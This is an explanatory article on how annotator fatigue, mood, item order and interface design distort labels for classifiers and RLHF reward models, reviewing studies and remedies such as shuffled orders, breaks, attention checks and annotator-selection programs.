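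Fatigue could explain that slow start, because the annotators had labelled up to 50 tweets before the second round. The share of hate speech labels fell from 33.5% in the first round to 31.8% in the second, and the share of offensive language labels fell from 59.0% to 54.4%. Models for offensive language scored worse against second-round labels, and Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as a possible reason. But models for hate speech showed no such pattern, although fatigue should have affected those labels too.

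Annotators in the second round had also read every tweet before and judged it on a related question, which could change their answers even if they were alert. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test for fatigue. If some annotators got new tweets in the second round, the repetition would be gone but any fatigue would remain. The group's published data, *tweet annotation experiments*, include whether annotators found the work boring, repetitive or depressing, so other researchers could check whether the drop came from bored annotators.

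### The 2022 pilot

A smaller study had already suggested that layout and order affect these labels. Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, had 1,007 crowd workers label 20 tweets. Some chose the best category on one screen, while others answered one question and saw a second only if their first answer called for it. The table uses Kern and colleagues' reported rates for this pilot, and its last column assumes that the shares add up to 100%.

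| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language | Neither or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech first; "yes" ends the tweet | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language first; "no" ends the tweet | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

In both two-question layouts, annotators shifted towards the answer that ended the questions about a tweet. This fits satisficing, and it resembles how annotators rejected fewer AI suggestions when they had to type a correction for each rejection. However, the conditional questions also restrict which labels are possible, since an annotator who did not find a tweet offensive was never asked whether it was hate speech.

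The order of the tweets seemed to matter more than the layout. Beck's thesis mentions a contrast effect in which annotators labelled 51% of moderately hateful tweets "hate speech" after less hateful tweets, but only 33% after more hateful ones. The gap is large, but 20 tweets are too few to estimate its size reliably. Neither study trained models on labels that differed only in what came before each tweet, so nobody knows how much of this contrast a model would learn.

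### When the model chooses the next item

Eckman and colleagues warned that putting items in a deliberate order may backfire. Active learning always uses a deliberate order. A model trains on a few labels and selects the unlabelled items it is least certain about, people label those, and the cycle repeats. This can save a lot of work because people don't label items that the model already gets right.

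The drawback is that hard items arrive together, often late in a session, when annotators may be tired. Suppose tiredness raises the error rate on hard items from 30% to 40% but leaves it at 5% on easy ones.

| Batch | Errors when rested | Errors when tired |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 10% hard items | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| Chosen by the model, 80% hard items | 25% | 33% |

The extra mistakes fall near the boundary between categories, where they can shift the model most. The shifted model then selects the next batch of examples to label. If everyone labels the same queue in the same order, they may also make the same mistakes.

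An item that divides people is also not always worth asking about. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) studies choices between two options and identifies two possible causes of an even split. The options may be about equally good, or one may be much better for a reason that few people notice. In the second case, a program that selects items by uncertainty counts the votes as informative, although they are little better than coin tosses. The analysis implies that selecting items well cannot make up for labelers' inattention.

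Active learning could also reduce some errors by selecting more hostile comments, because people tend to miss fewer targets when targets are common. Finding the overall effect on tired people would take an experiment with real annotators, but *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* uses simulated ones.

### How a reward model learns from people's choices

Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. They use these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then adjust the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers. A penalty keeps the chatbot's answers from changing too much from those it gave before this adjustment. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

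Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises that to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices fit the choices people made.

Some of those choices are careless. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, describe chatbot users who sometimes pick an answer at random:

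P(A chosen) = ½ + attentiveness × (p − ½)

If a fully attentive person has an 80% chance of picking A, and users' attentiveness is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, 65% of users choose A. A's lead in score falls from 1.39 to 0.62, but A stays ahead, as expected with random errors.

An influence that labellers share can instead favour one kind of answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people under emotional strain may prefer answers that comfort and validate the user. In one of their invented examples, 20% of choices come from people under such strain, and the strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick a certain kind of answer. That answer's overall share rises by 3 points, and collecting more choices doesn't reduce the shift. An even split becomes 53 to 47, which gives the favoured answer a lead of 0.12 in log-odds.

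Training can magnify this small lead. In the ideal case, the chatbot's odds of giving the favoured answer instead of the other grow by a factor of e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple. Real training only approximates this, and nobody has measured the original shift.

Uneven attention can make a reward model rank a worse answer above a better one. In an example from Xing, answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. Suppose people choose A over B 52.5% of the time and A over C 52.5% of the time, because A's advantages are hard to see, but choose B over C 62% of the time, because C's faults are obvious next to B. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, but if the three pairs appear equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. The reward model ranks B first because B beats C by a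 wider margin than A does.

Xing looked for traces of this in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. No single set of scores could fully explain which chatbots beat which (p = 0.008), but the misfit was tiny. It could also have arisen because different people asked different questions.

### Random and targeted errors in a reward model

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how much label error a reward model can tolerate. Anthropic had published about 160,000 pairs of chatbot answers, along with which answer people chose in each pair. Wu reversed some of these choices and trained two models on the data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

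With 10% of choices reversed at random, the smaller model's accuracy on the test pairs fell by only 0.9 points. But the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank faster, so a developer who checked only accuracy would notice little of the effect. For the smaller model, the gap halved when about 16% of choices were wrong, and for the larger one, when about 33% were.

The random errors also strengthened the correlation between an answer's length and its score, an effect the simple arithmetic does not predict. The correlation was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. As the evidence about quality weakened, the scores depended more on a superficial feature, so random error may do more than slow learning.

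Wu also compared errors on easy pairs, which had the largest score gaps, with errors on hard pairs, which had the smallest. Wu reversed 30% of all choices in each test.

| Choices reversed | Test pairs on which the smaller model's preference changed |
|---|---|
| Random pairs | 20% |
| Easy pairs | 23% |
| Hard pairs | 40% |

For comparison, reversing half of all choices at random, which leaves no signal, changed 44%. This is good evidence that where errors fall matters as much as how many there are. But the result overstates the effect of inattention, because Wu reversed every hard pair in the targeted group, and annotators who guessed would get about half of them right.

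### Tone, length and position

In 2024, Tom Hosking and colleagues warned that people notice fewer factual errors in answers with a confident tone. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) lists their work among the research on biases in feedback for language models. A reward model trained on labels with this bias could learn to reward a confident tone even when the facts are wrong.

More recent studies have measured how much people prefer longer answers. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), human judges of talking chatbots showed a significant bias of 12.9% towards longer responses. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of automated judges, found that people's preference for the longer answer was strongest in Hindi, where they chose it 85.6% of the time when judging relevance. Neither figure isolates the effect of length, because a longer answer may also contain more useful information. To isolate it, researchers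 would have to pad answers without adding information and see whether people still preferred them.

Position can affect people's choices even when the options are identical. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers inspected four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason. The human judges in *MTalk-Bench*, by contrast, showed almost no position bias (−1.76).

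Position bias is much easier to neutralise than length bias. If software randomly decides which answer appears on the left, a habit of clicking left favours good and bad answers equally, so it only adds random error. Randomising position doesn't remove a bias towards a particular length or tone, because these are part of the answer. A tired annotator who picks the longer answer without reading it will do so wherever it appears, and the reward model can learn this preference.

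### Attention and time spent

People do not always keep track of their choices. Wu had 50 crowd workers choose between pairs of chatbot answers, and sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it and asked them to explain why. The workers failed to object in 91% of 200 such trials, and many praised the rejected answer.

This result suggests that many of the preferences were weak or quickly forgotten. It does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the swap came after the choice. Some people also noticed and said nothing, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same answers again after three days and preferred the same one in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were less consistent than strong ones, so the researchers used only the strong ones to test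 their models.

Response times might help separate careful choices from careless ones. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Their choices alone showed which bar looked closer to the target but revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference.

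Response times are less informative when people have to read long answers. *ResponseRank* (2025) used response time as a sign of how strongly people preferred an answer, but the typical correlation between the two within one annotator's choices was only −0.08. Difficult comparisons can also take several minutes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed 419 seconds to choose between two answers, and 455 when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. A slow response may therefore mean that the annotator found the answers hard to separate, had a long text to read, read carefully or lost concentration.

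None of these studies isolates the effect of fatigue or mood on preference labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that direct evidence on the people who compare chatbot answers is limited, and most of what they cite on strain comes from content moderation. They predict that raters will prefer validating answers more strongly as they see more distressing material, but say that testing this requires companies' private records of individual raters. A company could test for fatigue by showing the same pairs of answers early in some raters' shifts and late in others', and checking whether the late group more often picks the longer or more confident answer.

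## Changes to the interface and the task

Most proposed remedies for these errors change the order of the items, the timing of the work or the layout of the screen. Researchers have tested few of them by comparing the labels people gave with correct ones. They have tested short breaks most directly, and the clearest effect was on how long people kept working.

### A separate order for each annotator

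Crowdsourcing projects usually shuffle a batch of items once and show it to everyone in that order. Mathur and colleagues proposed shuffling it separately for each annotator, so that averaging the labels would reduce the errors caused by preceding items.

Shen and colleagues doubt that shuffling is enough, because a random order still contains runs of similar items. A shuffled batch of 100 faces, half happy and half unhappy, contains about three runs of five or more of the same kind. Whether such runs shift ratings is less certain, because the evidence is mostly correlations in four of ten orders. *Affective Priming in Emotional Annotations and its Effect on Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) raises the same concern about recorded speech, because raters compare each clip with what they have just heard, even when the clips are out of their original order.

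Whether shuffling is enough depends on how many people label each item. Shen and colleagues had in mind emotion datasets with very few annotators, such as one in which two people labelled 36,000 images. The table shows how much error remains in the average rating if the preceding items typically move each rating up or down by 5 points.

| Annotators per item | Same order for everyone | Separate orders |
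|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 15 | 5.0 | 1.3 |

With one or two annotators, most of the error stays in each label. Shuffling the items is still better than sorting them by source or topic, because it keeps the errors unrelated to content.

Shen and colleagues suggest using several fixed orders and giving each one to several annotators. This is a good way to measure order effects, because researchers can compare the average label for the same item in different orders. However, giving each annotator a separate order removes the effects better. Fifteen annotators spread over five orders would leave a typical error of 2.2 points, compared with 1.3 for fifteen separate orders.

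Giving each annotator the tweets in a different order would also have helped Beck and colleagues, who could not tell whether annotators applied the label "hate speech" less often towards the end of a batch because they were tired or because the later tweets were milder. Each tweet would then have come early for some annotators and late for others.

No one seems to have tested whether separate orders make labels more accurate. The change takes little work, though the software has to record what each person saw and when. Shen and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the number of orders grows, so a manager who judged the project by its kappa might reverse a change that had improved the averages.

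### Balanced orders

A balanced order replaces luck with a plan. In 1949 the statistician Evan Williams published designs in which every item appears equally often in each position and follows every other item equally often. For four comments and four annotators, one such design is:

| Annotator | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | D | C |
| Ben | B | C | A | D |
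| Cara | C | D | B | A |
| Dev | D | A | C | B |

Ben sees comment B first, while Ana sees it right after A, Cara right after D and Dev right after C. Full balance takes at least as many annotators as items, so a batch of 50 tweets would need at least 50 annotators, but many projects can afford only three or five.

An easier version balances the order by kind of item. The software could show each borderline comment after a hostile one to half of the annotators and after a mild one to the other half. The project would have to know roughly which comments are hostile before anyone labels them, but a model's guesses would be enough, because a wrong guess only makes the balance less exact.

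Shen and colleagues also suggest choosing orders that avoid priming, for instance by breaking up long runs. But annotators could then start guessing from the pattern. If hostile comments never come more than two in a row, an annotator who expects a harmless one after two hostile ones will always be right, whereas in a random order that expectation would be the gambler's fallacy. No one has properly tested either kind of balancing on labels.

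*Affective Priming Score* (2025) proposes a method that searches finished data for items that earlier ones may have influenced. A program classifying emotions made significantly fewer mistakes on sequences without these items. But dropping ambiguous items would reduce mistakes whether or not priming had made them ambiguous. A convincing test would therefore compare this method with removing equally ambiguous items that show no sign of priming.

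### Practice items at the start

Calibration items are practice items that everyone labels first, to work out what each label or score means before their answers count. The evidence for using them is indirect. In the translation data, a worker's previous score influenced the next one about a third as much in the last third of a batch as in the first. Räbiger's students took about 25 tweets to settle into a steady pace. If early labels are the least reliable, a project could have workers start with items it doesn't need.

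Discarding annotators' practice labels wastes less work if the effect of practice lasts longer. Discarding the first 25 labels of every batch of 100 would waste a quarter of the work, but if annotators needed to practise only once, discarding 25 labels from someone who does ten batches would waste 2.5%. Nobody knows whether an annotator who has settled on a standard keeps it until the next batch.

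Badly chosen practice items could shift every annotator's standard in the same wrong direction. Scholer and colleagues found that people who began with poor documents scored later ones more generously. If all the practice comments were vicious, annotators might begin the real batch too lenient towards ordinary insults, and averaging their labels would not correct that shared error. Practice items that cover the whole range, with agreed answers shown afterwards, should reduce this risk.

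Fuller training has somewhat better support. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) cites a 2011 meta-analysis by Petra Bayerl and Karsten Paul, which found that annotators agreed more when their training was better and more intensive. But training that teaches everyone the same mistake will also raise agreement. Researchers could test calibration items by giving them to half of the annotators, starting the other half on the real batch, and comparing the two groups' accuracy on the first 25 real items.

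### Short breaks and small diversions

*Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues, 2013) tested breaks on 270 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker rated Wikipedia articles, decided whether database entries referred to the same thing, or answered quick yes-or-no questions about images. Within each task, 30 people had no breaks, 30 occasionally got a comic to read, and 30 got a game of chance in which they could bet part of their earnings. The game did not change average pay. Everyone had at least an hour of work available and could stop at any time.

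The main measure was how much work people did before leaving. The paper gives regression coefficients, which the table converts to ratios on the usual assumption that the model predicts the logarithm of the number of tasks.

| Task | Work done with comics, compared with no breaks | Work done with the game, compared with no breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Rating Wikipedia articles | 4.6 times | 3.0 times |
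| Matching database entries | 2.8 times | 1.3 times (not significant) |
| Questions about images | 1.5 times (not significant) | 0.5 times |

Rzeszotarski and colleagues write that breaks seemed to push people away from the image task, but their figures show this only when the break was a game. They suggest that a game interrupts someone who is making rapid, easy judgements, and that breaks work better when they resemble the task. Some people may also have kept working because they hoped to win the game, rather than because it rested them.

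Breaks did not significantly change speed or accuracy, which the researchers measured using items with known answers. Both improved slightly, and the researchers present this as a benefit in their discussion, but differences that small could be due to chance. With 30 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest gain.

Accuracy is hard to compare when breaks change which workers keep labeling. Suppose a comic shown during a break leads tired workers to label for another half hour. Average accuracy could then fall even if the comic improved each worker's labeling. Researchers could avoid this by having everyone label the same number of items and comparing accuracy at the same position in the sequence. Mackworth's clock experiments had a fixed length, and a half-hour break restored people's ability to spot the signals.

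The same group followed this up with *And Now for Something Completely Different* (Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues, 2015), which tested "micro-diversions": either a dice game for part of the workers' earnings or the next instalment of a story. The main results here come from *Crowdsourcing Workflows With Microdiversions*, a reader's notes on the paper. The diversions came about every ten minutes, and workers could skip them. Both raised retention by 20% on the Wikipedia task. On the database task, the story had a similar effect but the game had none. On the image task, people at first left sooner and later stayed longer. Accuracy did not change on any task.

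The two studies used the same three tasks and similar games, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Together they are fairly good evidence that breaks keep people working on tasks that involve reading, but they give no good reason to expect breaks to improve the labels.

van der Veeken (2021), in *Conversation Workflows with Micro-breaks in Conversational Crowdsourcing*, reports a slight rise in quality when a chatbot that handed out the tasks also proposed breaks. Each of the two experiments had only ten participants, so this could easily be luck. A more useful observation is that workers took fewer breaks than they said they wanted. A "take a break" button may do little for people paid by the item unless the client also pays for the time. A paid 30-second pause every ten minutes would add about 5% to the cost of labour.

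Chat-style task pages have a similar record to breaks. In a doctoral thesis, Qiu found that they improved retention whatever mood workers were in.

### Variety and the cost of switching

Mixing different kinds of task could relieve boredom and space out similar items. Spacing seems to matter, since the influence of earlier images faded quickly in the skin-lesion judgements that Ren and colleagues analysed.

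The drawback of switching tasks is that people are slower just afterward, because they have to recall a different set of rules. Suppose an item takes 10 seconds and each switch adds 3. Switching after every item makes the work take 30% longer, while switching after every 25 items adds only about 1%. Blocks of 25 would therefore relieve boredom with little lost time, but nearly every item would still follow one of the same kind. Separating similar items would require switching after every item, which adds the full 30%.

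Switching may also lower quality. In a 2015 study of 338 crowd workers, Walter Lasecki and colleagues reported that people performed significantly worse when related small tasks came out of their natural order or with delays between them. This doesn't rule out mixing unrelated items, such as separate tweets, because workers don't need to carry context from one to the next. A fair experiment would compare separate blocks, mixed items and blocks with breaks, and count correct labels per paid hour.

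### Layout, scrolling and what other people would say

Robert Munro's *Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2021) is a handbook for people who run labelling projects. Klie and colleagues, who cite him as Monarch, say it covers quality control in more detail than the other guides they reviewed. Munro advises keeping the item and the buttons in fixed places and avoiding scrolling, so that annotators spend their effort on the item rather than on navigating the screen.

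This is sensible, because saving half a second on each item saves more than eight minutes over 1,000 items. Less scrolling may also reduce skipping. *Tracing How Annotators Think* found that people comparing chatbot answers disproportionately skipped the later parts, and an ending below the edge of the screen is even easier to miss.

But a screen that is easy to use also makes it easier to label without thinking. If "not hostile" is always under the same finger, a bored annotator can press it 50 times in a row. In the experiment by Kern and colleagues, the layout that took the fewest clicks also produced the fewest "offensive" and "hate speech" labels, possibly because annotators were satisficing. Making every answer take the same effort may matter more than convenience, because tired people would then have no easier answer to fall back on. Nobody seems to have tested whether a fixed layout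 or less scrolling keeps annotators accurate as they tire.

Munro also recommends asking annotators what they think other people would answer. This can make it easier for them to report an unpopular reading, and their predictions give the project information that a vote does not. In 2017 Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose ten people judge a comment that contains an insult in little-known slang. Three recognise it, label the comment "hostile" and guess that only 20% of annotators will do the same. The other seven see nothing wrong and guess that 5% will say "hostile". The average prediction is 9.5%, but the actual share is 30%, so "hostile" is surprisingly popular and becomes the final label, although a majority vote would have rejected it.

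Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on general knowledge, prices of artworks and diagnoses of skin lesions, and it made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. It is one of the few methods that can correct an error that most annotators share. It works only if some people know the right answer and also know that most others will miss it. That is plausible for slang but not for priming, because an annotator whose rating has shifted after reading a death threat doesn't know that everyone else's has shifted too. The extra question also adds work to every item, which could tire annotators.

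### Attention checks and hidden repeats

An attention check is an item with an obvious answer, such as an instruction to choose the third option. It can easily miss people whose attention lapses only some of the time. If each item has two options, an annotator who clicks at random on a fifth of the items has a 90% chance of passing any one check and a 73% chance of passing three.

Passing attention checks also doesn't show that people understand the task. Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, asked crowd workers to rate the stance of web search results on zoos or social networks, from strongly opposed to strongly in favour. They excluded workers who failed attention checks, but the remaining workers still barely agreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21.

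The translation batches that Mathur and colleagues analysed included more thorough checks. Each batch of 100 contained 70 ordinary machine translations, 10 repeats, 10 deliberately damaged copies and 10 translations by a human expert. A careful worker should give the repeats similar scores, score the damaged copies below the originals, and score the expert's translations highly. These checks needed no gold labels, because the project had made the damaged copies itself.

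These checks took up 30% of every batch, and workers who failed them had supplied about a fifth of all the scores, so only about 56% of the scores were ordinary judgements from accepted workers. The workers who passed still showed an order effect, because screening individuals can't remove an error that careful people also make.

Projects could use checks to detect fatigue by placing comparable ones early and late in a session, but a single annotator will never see enough of them. Detecting a rise in errors from 10% to 15% with reasonable confidence takes about 700 checks at each end of the session, or 70 annotators who each see ten early and ten late. The pooled results would show whether annotators in general were getting worse, and so whether batches should be shorter, but not which annotators were tired.

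### Annotators who pass the work to a language model

A bored annotator can now paste an item into a chatbot and copy the answer. In a study published in 2025, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of responses to a crowdsourced summarising task involved a language model when the instructions did not mention such models. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. Summaries written with a model were good but similar to one another. Asking workers not to use a model also reduced the number of important keywords in the summaries.

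Clicking a label takes less effort than writing a summary, so people may be less tempted to delegate it, but delegating no longer requires them to copy anything. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that filled in online surveys by itself and passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. His result shows that a determined person could cheat this way, but it doesn't measure how many people do. Attention checks rely on inattentive people making mistakes, and a language model can avoid those mistakes because it processes every word.

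Hidden repeats are little better, since a model usually gives the same answer twice. An annotator who delegates every label to a model could look like the most reliable person on the project. Near-perfect consistency might even be a warning sign, since the workers in *Consistency is Key* often contradicted their own earlier labels.

The effect on the data depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose three people vote on each item, which has two possible labels. Each person has a 30% chance of copying the same model's answer, which is wrong on 10% of items, and otherwise labels independently with 80% accuracy.

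| | Majority wrong, nobody uses the model | Majority wrong, 30% use it |
|---|---|---|
| Items the model gets right | 10% | 5% |
| Items the model gets wrong | 10% | 41% |
| All items | 10.4% | 8.9% |

The dataset becomes slightly more accurate overall, but nearly half of its remaining errors are on the 10% of items the model gets wrong. A model trained on these labels would learn those errors, and a test that used the labels would overstate the original model's accuracy, just as GPT-4's score rose when people had seen its suggestions.

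A project could check whether annotators are delegating their work to models by comparing their mistakes with those of popular models on items with known answers. Matching a model's correct answers is not evidence of delegation, but repeatedly making the same unusual mistakes as a model would be suspicious. It would not be proof, because people and models find some of the same items hard.

### A checklist of biases

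Draws and colleagues wanted clients to think about such problems before collecting labels. They adapted a 12-question checklist that Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony had written in 2011 for business decisions. To see how widely it applied, three members of Draws's team went through 27 studies from a leading crowdsourcing conference between 2018 and 2020 and recorded which biases could have affected the workers.

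| Bias | What the client should ask | Studies possibly affected, of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Do workers gain from judging some items differently? | 8 |
| Affect heuristic | Could liking an item sway them? | 15 |
| Groupthink | Can they tell what others answered? | 4 |
| Salience | Could something eye-catching sway them? | 25 |
| Confirmation | Might they look for what they already believe? | 16 |
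| Availability | Does the task invite stereotypes? | 19 |
| Anchoring | Could one item or fact become a reference point? | 22 |
| Halo effect | Could irrelevant information colour their judgement? | 21 |
| Sunk cost | Do they know in advance how long the task takes? | 11 |
| Overconfidence | Might they overrate their own ability? | 15 |
| Disaster neglect | Do they know what happens if they do badly? | 9 |
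| Loss aversion | Might they fear not getting paid? | 6 |

Only eight of the 27 papers discussed any of the biases that the reviewers had marked. This figure is more informative than the counts in the table, which do not show that a bias occurred. The reviewers marked "yes" whenever they had good reason to think a bias might have occurred, and almost any screen has something eye-catching on it.

The checklist by Draws and colleagues has no separate question about fatigue or mood. They mention satisficing under self-interest and priming under the affect heuristic, and under sunk cost they warn that work may get worse towards the end of a long task. A client worried about tired annotators would have to add a question about session length.

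Draws and colleagues also tried the checklist on their own project about search results. It led them to suspect three biases, so they asked workers what they thought and knew about the topic. Workers who favoured zoos or social networks tended to rate the results as more favourable (a correlation of 0.27), which suggests confirmation bias. Workers' first ratings also correlated with the average of their later ones (0.31), which the researchers read as anchoring. A simpler explanation is that some people rate everything higher than others do, including the first item. The researchers found no halo effect.

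For the main study they dropped the ambiguous search results, admitted only workers with a strong record on the platform and covered nine topics. Alpha rose from 0.21 to 0.79, and both correlations fell to nearly zero. Because the researchers changed the items and the workers at the same time, the effects of the two changes can't be separated. Removing ambiguous items raises agreement even if nobody labels any better. The stricter entry rules may have mattered less, since Klie and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Jonathan Kummerfeld that found no clear link between workers' approval rates and the quality of their work.

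The disappearance of the correlations is also weak evidence that the biases had gone. The second study had only 56 workers, so a true correlation of 0.27 would fail to reach significance about half the time. The team got the idea of dropping ambiguous results from looking at where workers disagreed, not from the checklist. The checklist did prompt the team to collect information it would otherwise have lacked, which took two extra questions per worker. The approach would suit a project that can remove ambiguous items, but a content moderator has to judge whatever people post.

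### What dataset papers report

Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, of which 314 reported human annotation or checking. They rated quality management as excellent in about 25% of the papers with human annotators, sufficient in 45% and subpar in 30%. The table shows the share that reported some common methods.

| Method | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Measuring agreement | 52% |
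| A separate step to check the labels | 41% |
| A pilot study | 22% |
| Training annotators | 18% |
| Estimating the error rate of the finished data | 18% |
| Control questions with known answers | 9% |
| Discarding labels because of the time they took | 3% |

Klie and colleagues list tiredness and distraction among the causes of labels that drift over time, yet none of the methods they counted deals with the order of items, breaks or session length. They also note that few studies have thoroughly measured how these methods affect quality.

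These figures are probably somewhat inaccurate. They may be too low, because teams may train annotators or run pilots without reporting it. But the sample favoured popular datasets from leading conferences, so Klie and colleagues think it makes the field look better than it is. The ratings are also one person's judgement, since the first author labelled all the papers and nobody else labelled them independently. The labelling took more than 100 hours, and the first author checked it several times.

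Even careful checking can miss most errors. The creators of TACRED, a dataset about relations between people, organisations and other things named in a sentence, inspected 300 finished labels and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Another team later checked the whole dataset and put the figure at 23.9%. Klie and colleagues use this case to argue for larger samples, of at least 500 items, but chance does not explain the gap. A random sample of 300 from data with 23.9% errors would almost always show between 19% and 29%. Either the sample was unrepresentative or the two teams applied different standards. Checkers who see an existing label may also accept it too readily, as annotators do with a model's suggestions. Hiding the label and asking checkers to choose their own would remove that influence.

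## Choosing annotators by their current state

Besides shuffling items and scheduling breaks for everyone, a project could estimate how attentive, cheerful or tired each annotator is and use the estimate to decide who labels the next item. Several research groups have built programs that do this, but they tested them mostly on simulated people. The results therefore largely show what would happen if the programs' assumptions about fatigue and mood were right.

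### Ranking annotators by past accuracy

The usual approach to choosing annotators ignores their current state. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes several common ways to estimate an annotator's accuracy. Clients hide items with known answers in the work, give a test before the job starts, check the annotator's approval rate on earlier jobs, or compare each annotator's answers with everyone else's.

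The last method needs no gold labels. A program takes the majority vote as its first guess at the right labels and scores each annotator against it. It then works out the labels again, giving more weight to annotators who scored well, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

If errors are independent and an item has two possible labels, the best weight for the vote of an annotator with accuracy p is log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others 60%. Their weights are 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the first always overrules the other two, and the final label is right 90% of the time. An unweighted majority vote would be right 79% of the time.

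If the first annotator gets tired and drops to 60% accuracy but the weights stay the same, the final label is right 60% of the time, compared with 65% for a plain majority. The outdated weights lower accuracy by five points, less than half of what weighting gained while they were correct.

Active learning can use the same estimates to choose annotators. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) separates methods that choose the item first from methods that choose the item and the annotator together. A common way to choose both is to multiply the item's usefulness to the model by the annotator's expected accuracy. An item with a usefulness of 0.9 whose best available annotator is 60% accurate scores 0.54, so it ranks below an item with a usefulness of 0.7 whose best annotator is 90% accurate, which scores 0.63.

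### Accuracy that changes over time

In 2010 Pinar Donmez, Jaime Carbonell and Jeff Schneider proposed a model in which an annotator's accuracy changes in small random steps, up or down. The average step is zero, so the model has no built-in decline in accuracy. *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* (2016) lists some reasons accuracy might change: people learn, their knowledge goes out of date, workers come and go, and clients send new kinds of material.

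Records from a commercial platform suggest that a worker's long-run average accuracy can be a very poor guide to their accuracy on a particular set of tasks. *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) contains six million labels that 2,413 workers gave over about six months. A worker's accuracy on one set of tasks sometimes differed from their overall accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Tiredness may not explain these gaps, because the sets required different skills, such as comparing gestures or facial expressions.

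Wang and colleagues also studied two workers who had each given more than 50,000 labels. Their accuracy on one set correlated moderately (above 0.3) with their accuracy on the sets just before it. Recent work may therefore be a better guide to a worker's current accuracy than a lifetime average, though the correlation may also have arisen because neighbouring sets were similar.

Estimates of an annotator's accuracy are noisier when they use only recent work. If an annotator is 90% accurate, an estimate from 200 items with known answers will typically be off by about 2 percentage points, and an estimate from the last 20 by nearly 7. A program that reacts quickly enough to detect tiredness will therefore also react to chance variation in the annotator's score.

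### An attention curve for each worker

One way around this problem is to assume in advance how attention changes. Tu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd*, assumed that a typical worker's attention rises during a warm-up, peaks and then falls, and that labels are more reliable when attention is high. They measured time by the number of tasks completed. Their program alternates between estimating the right labels and estimating each worker's reliability and attention curve. They also assumed that similar items tend to have the same label.

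The general shape is plausible, since Liao and colleagues found that disagreement with the majority first fell and then rose as people worked without a break. For the exact shape, Tu and colleagues borrowed the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts:

attention at task i ∝ e^(−m) × m^i / i!, where m = N / λ

Here N is the number of tasks the worker receives, and the program estimates λ for each worker. The curve peaks near task N/λ, but the researchers interpret λ itself as the number of tasks that suits the worker, after which attention declines. The two agree only when λ is the square root of N. For a worker with 100 tasks and a λ of 20, the curve would peak around the 5th task rather than the 20th, so a client should be wary of using λ as a work limit.

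To test the curve, the researchers generated new answers from it and compared their program with a version that left attention out. Modelling attention raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points, but the program had an advantage because it was built with the same curve shape that had produced the errors. On three sets of workers' original answers, about dogs, birds and quiz questions, the version without attention beat majority voting by 5 to 11 points. The researchers report no result on those answers for the version with attention, so they have not shown that the curve helps with real workers.

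### A recommender that uses mood and fatigue

In *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning*, a master's thesis at the University of Coimbra, Diana Mortágua built a program that recommends an annotator much as a shop recommends a product. It works in five steps:

1. The model being trained picks the item it is least certain about and lists the labels it considers likely.
2. For each of 30 simulated annotators, the recommender looks up their past accuracy, both overall and on those labels.
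3. It adds 6% for every point by which the person's mood is above their own average on a scale from 1 to 10, and subtracts 6% for every point below.
4. It counts how many labels the person has given in the current part of the working day and the part before. At 50 labels it subtracts 2%, and it subtracts another 2% at every 20 more. A second version subtracts 4% each time.
5. It combines these figures into a score and sends the item to the person with the highest one.

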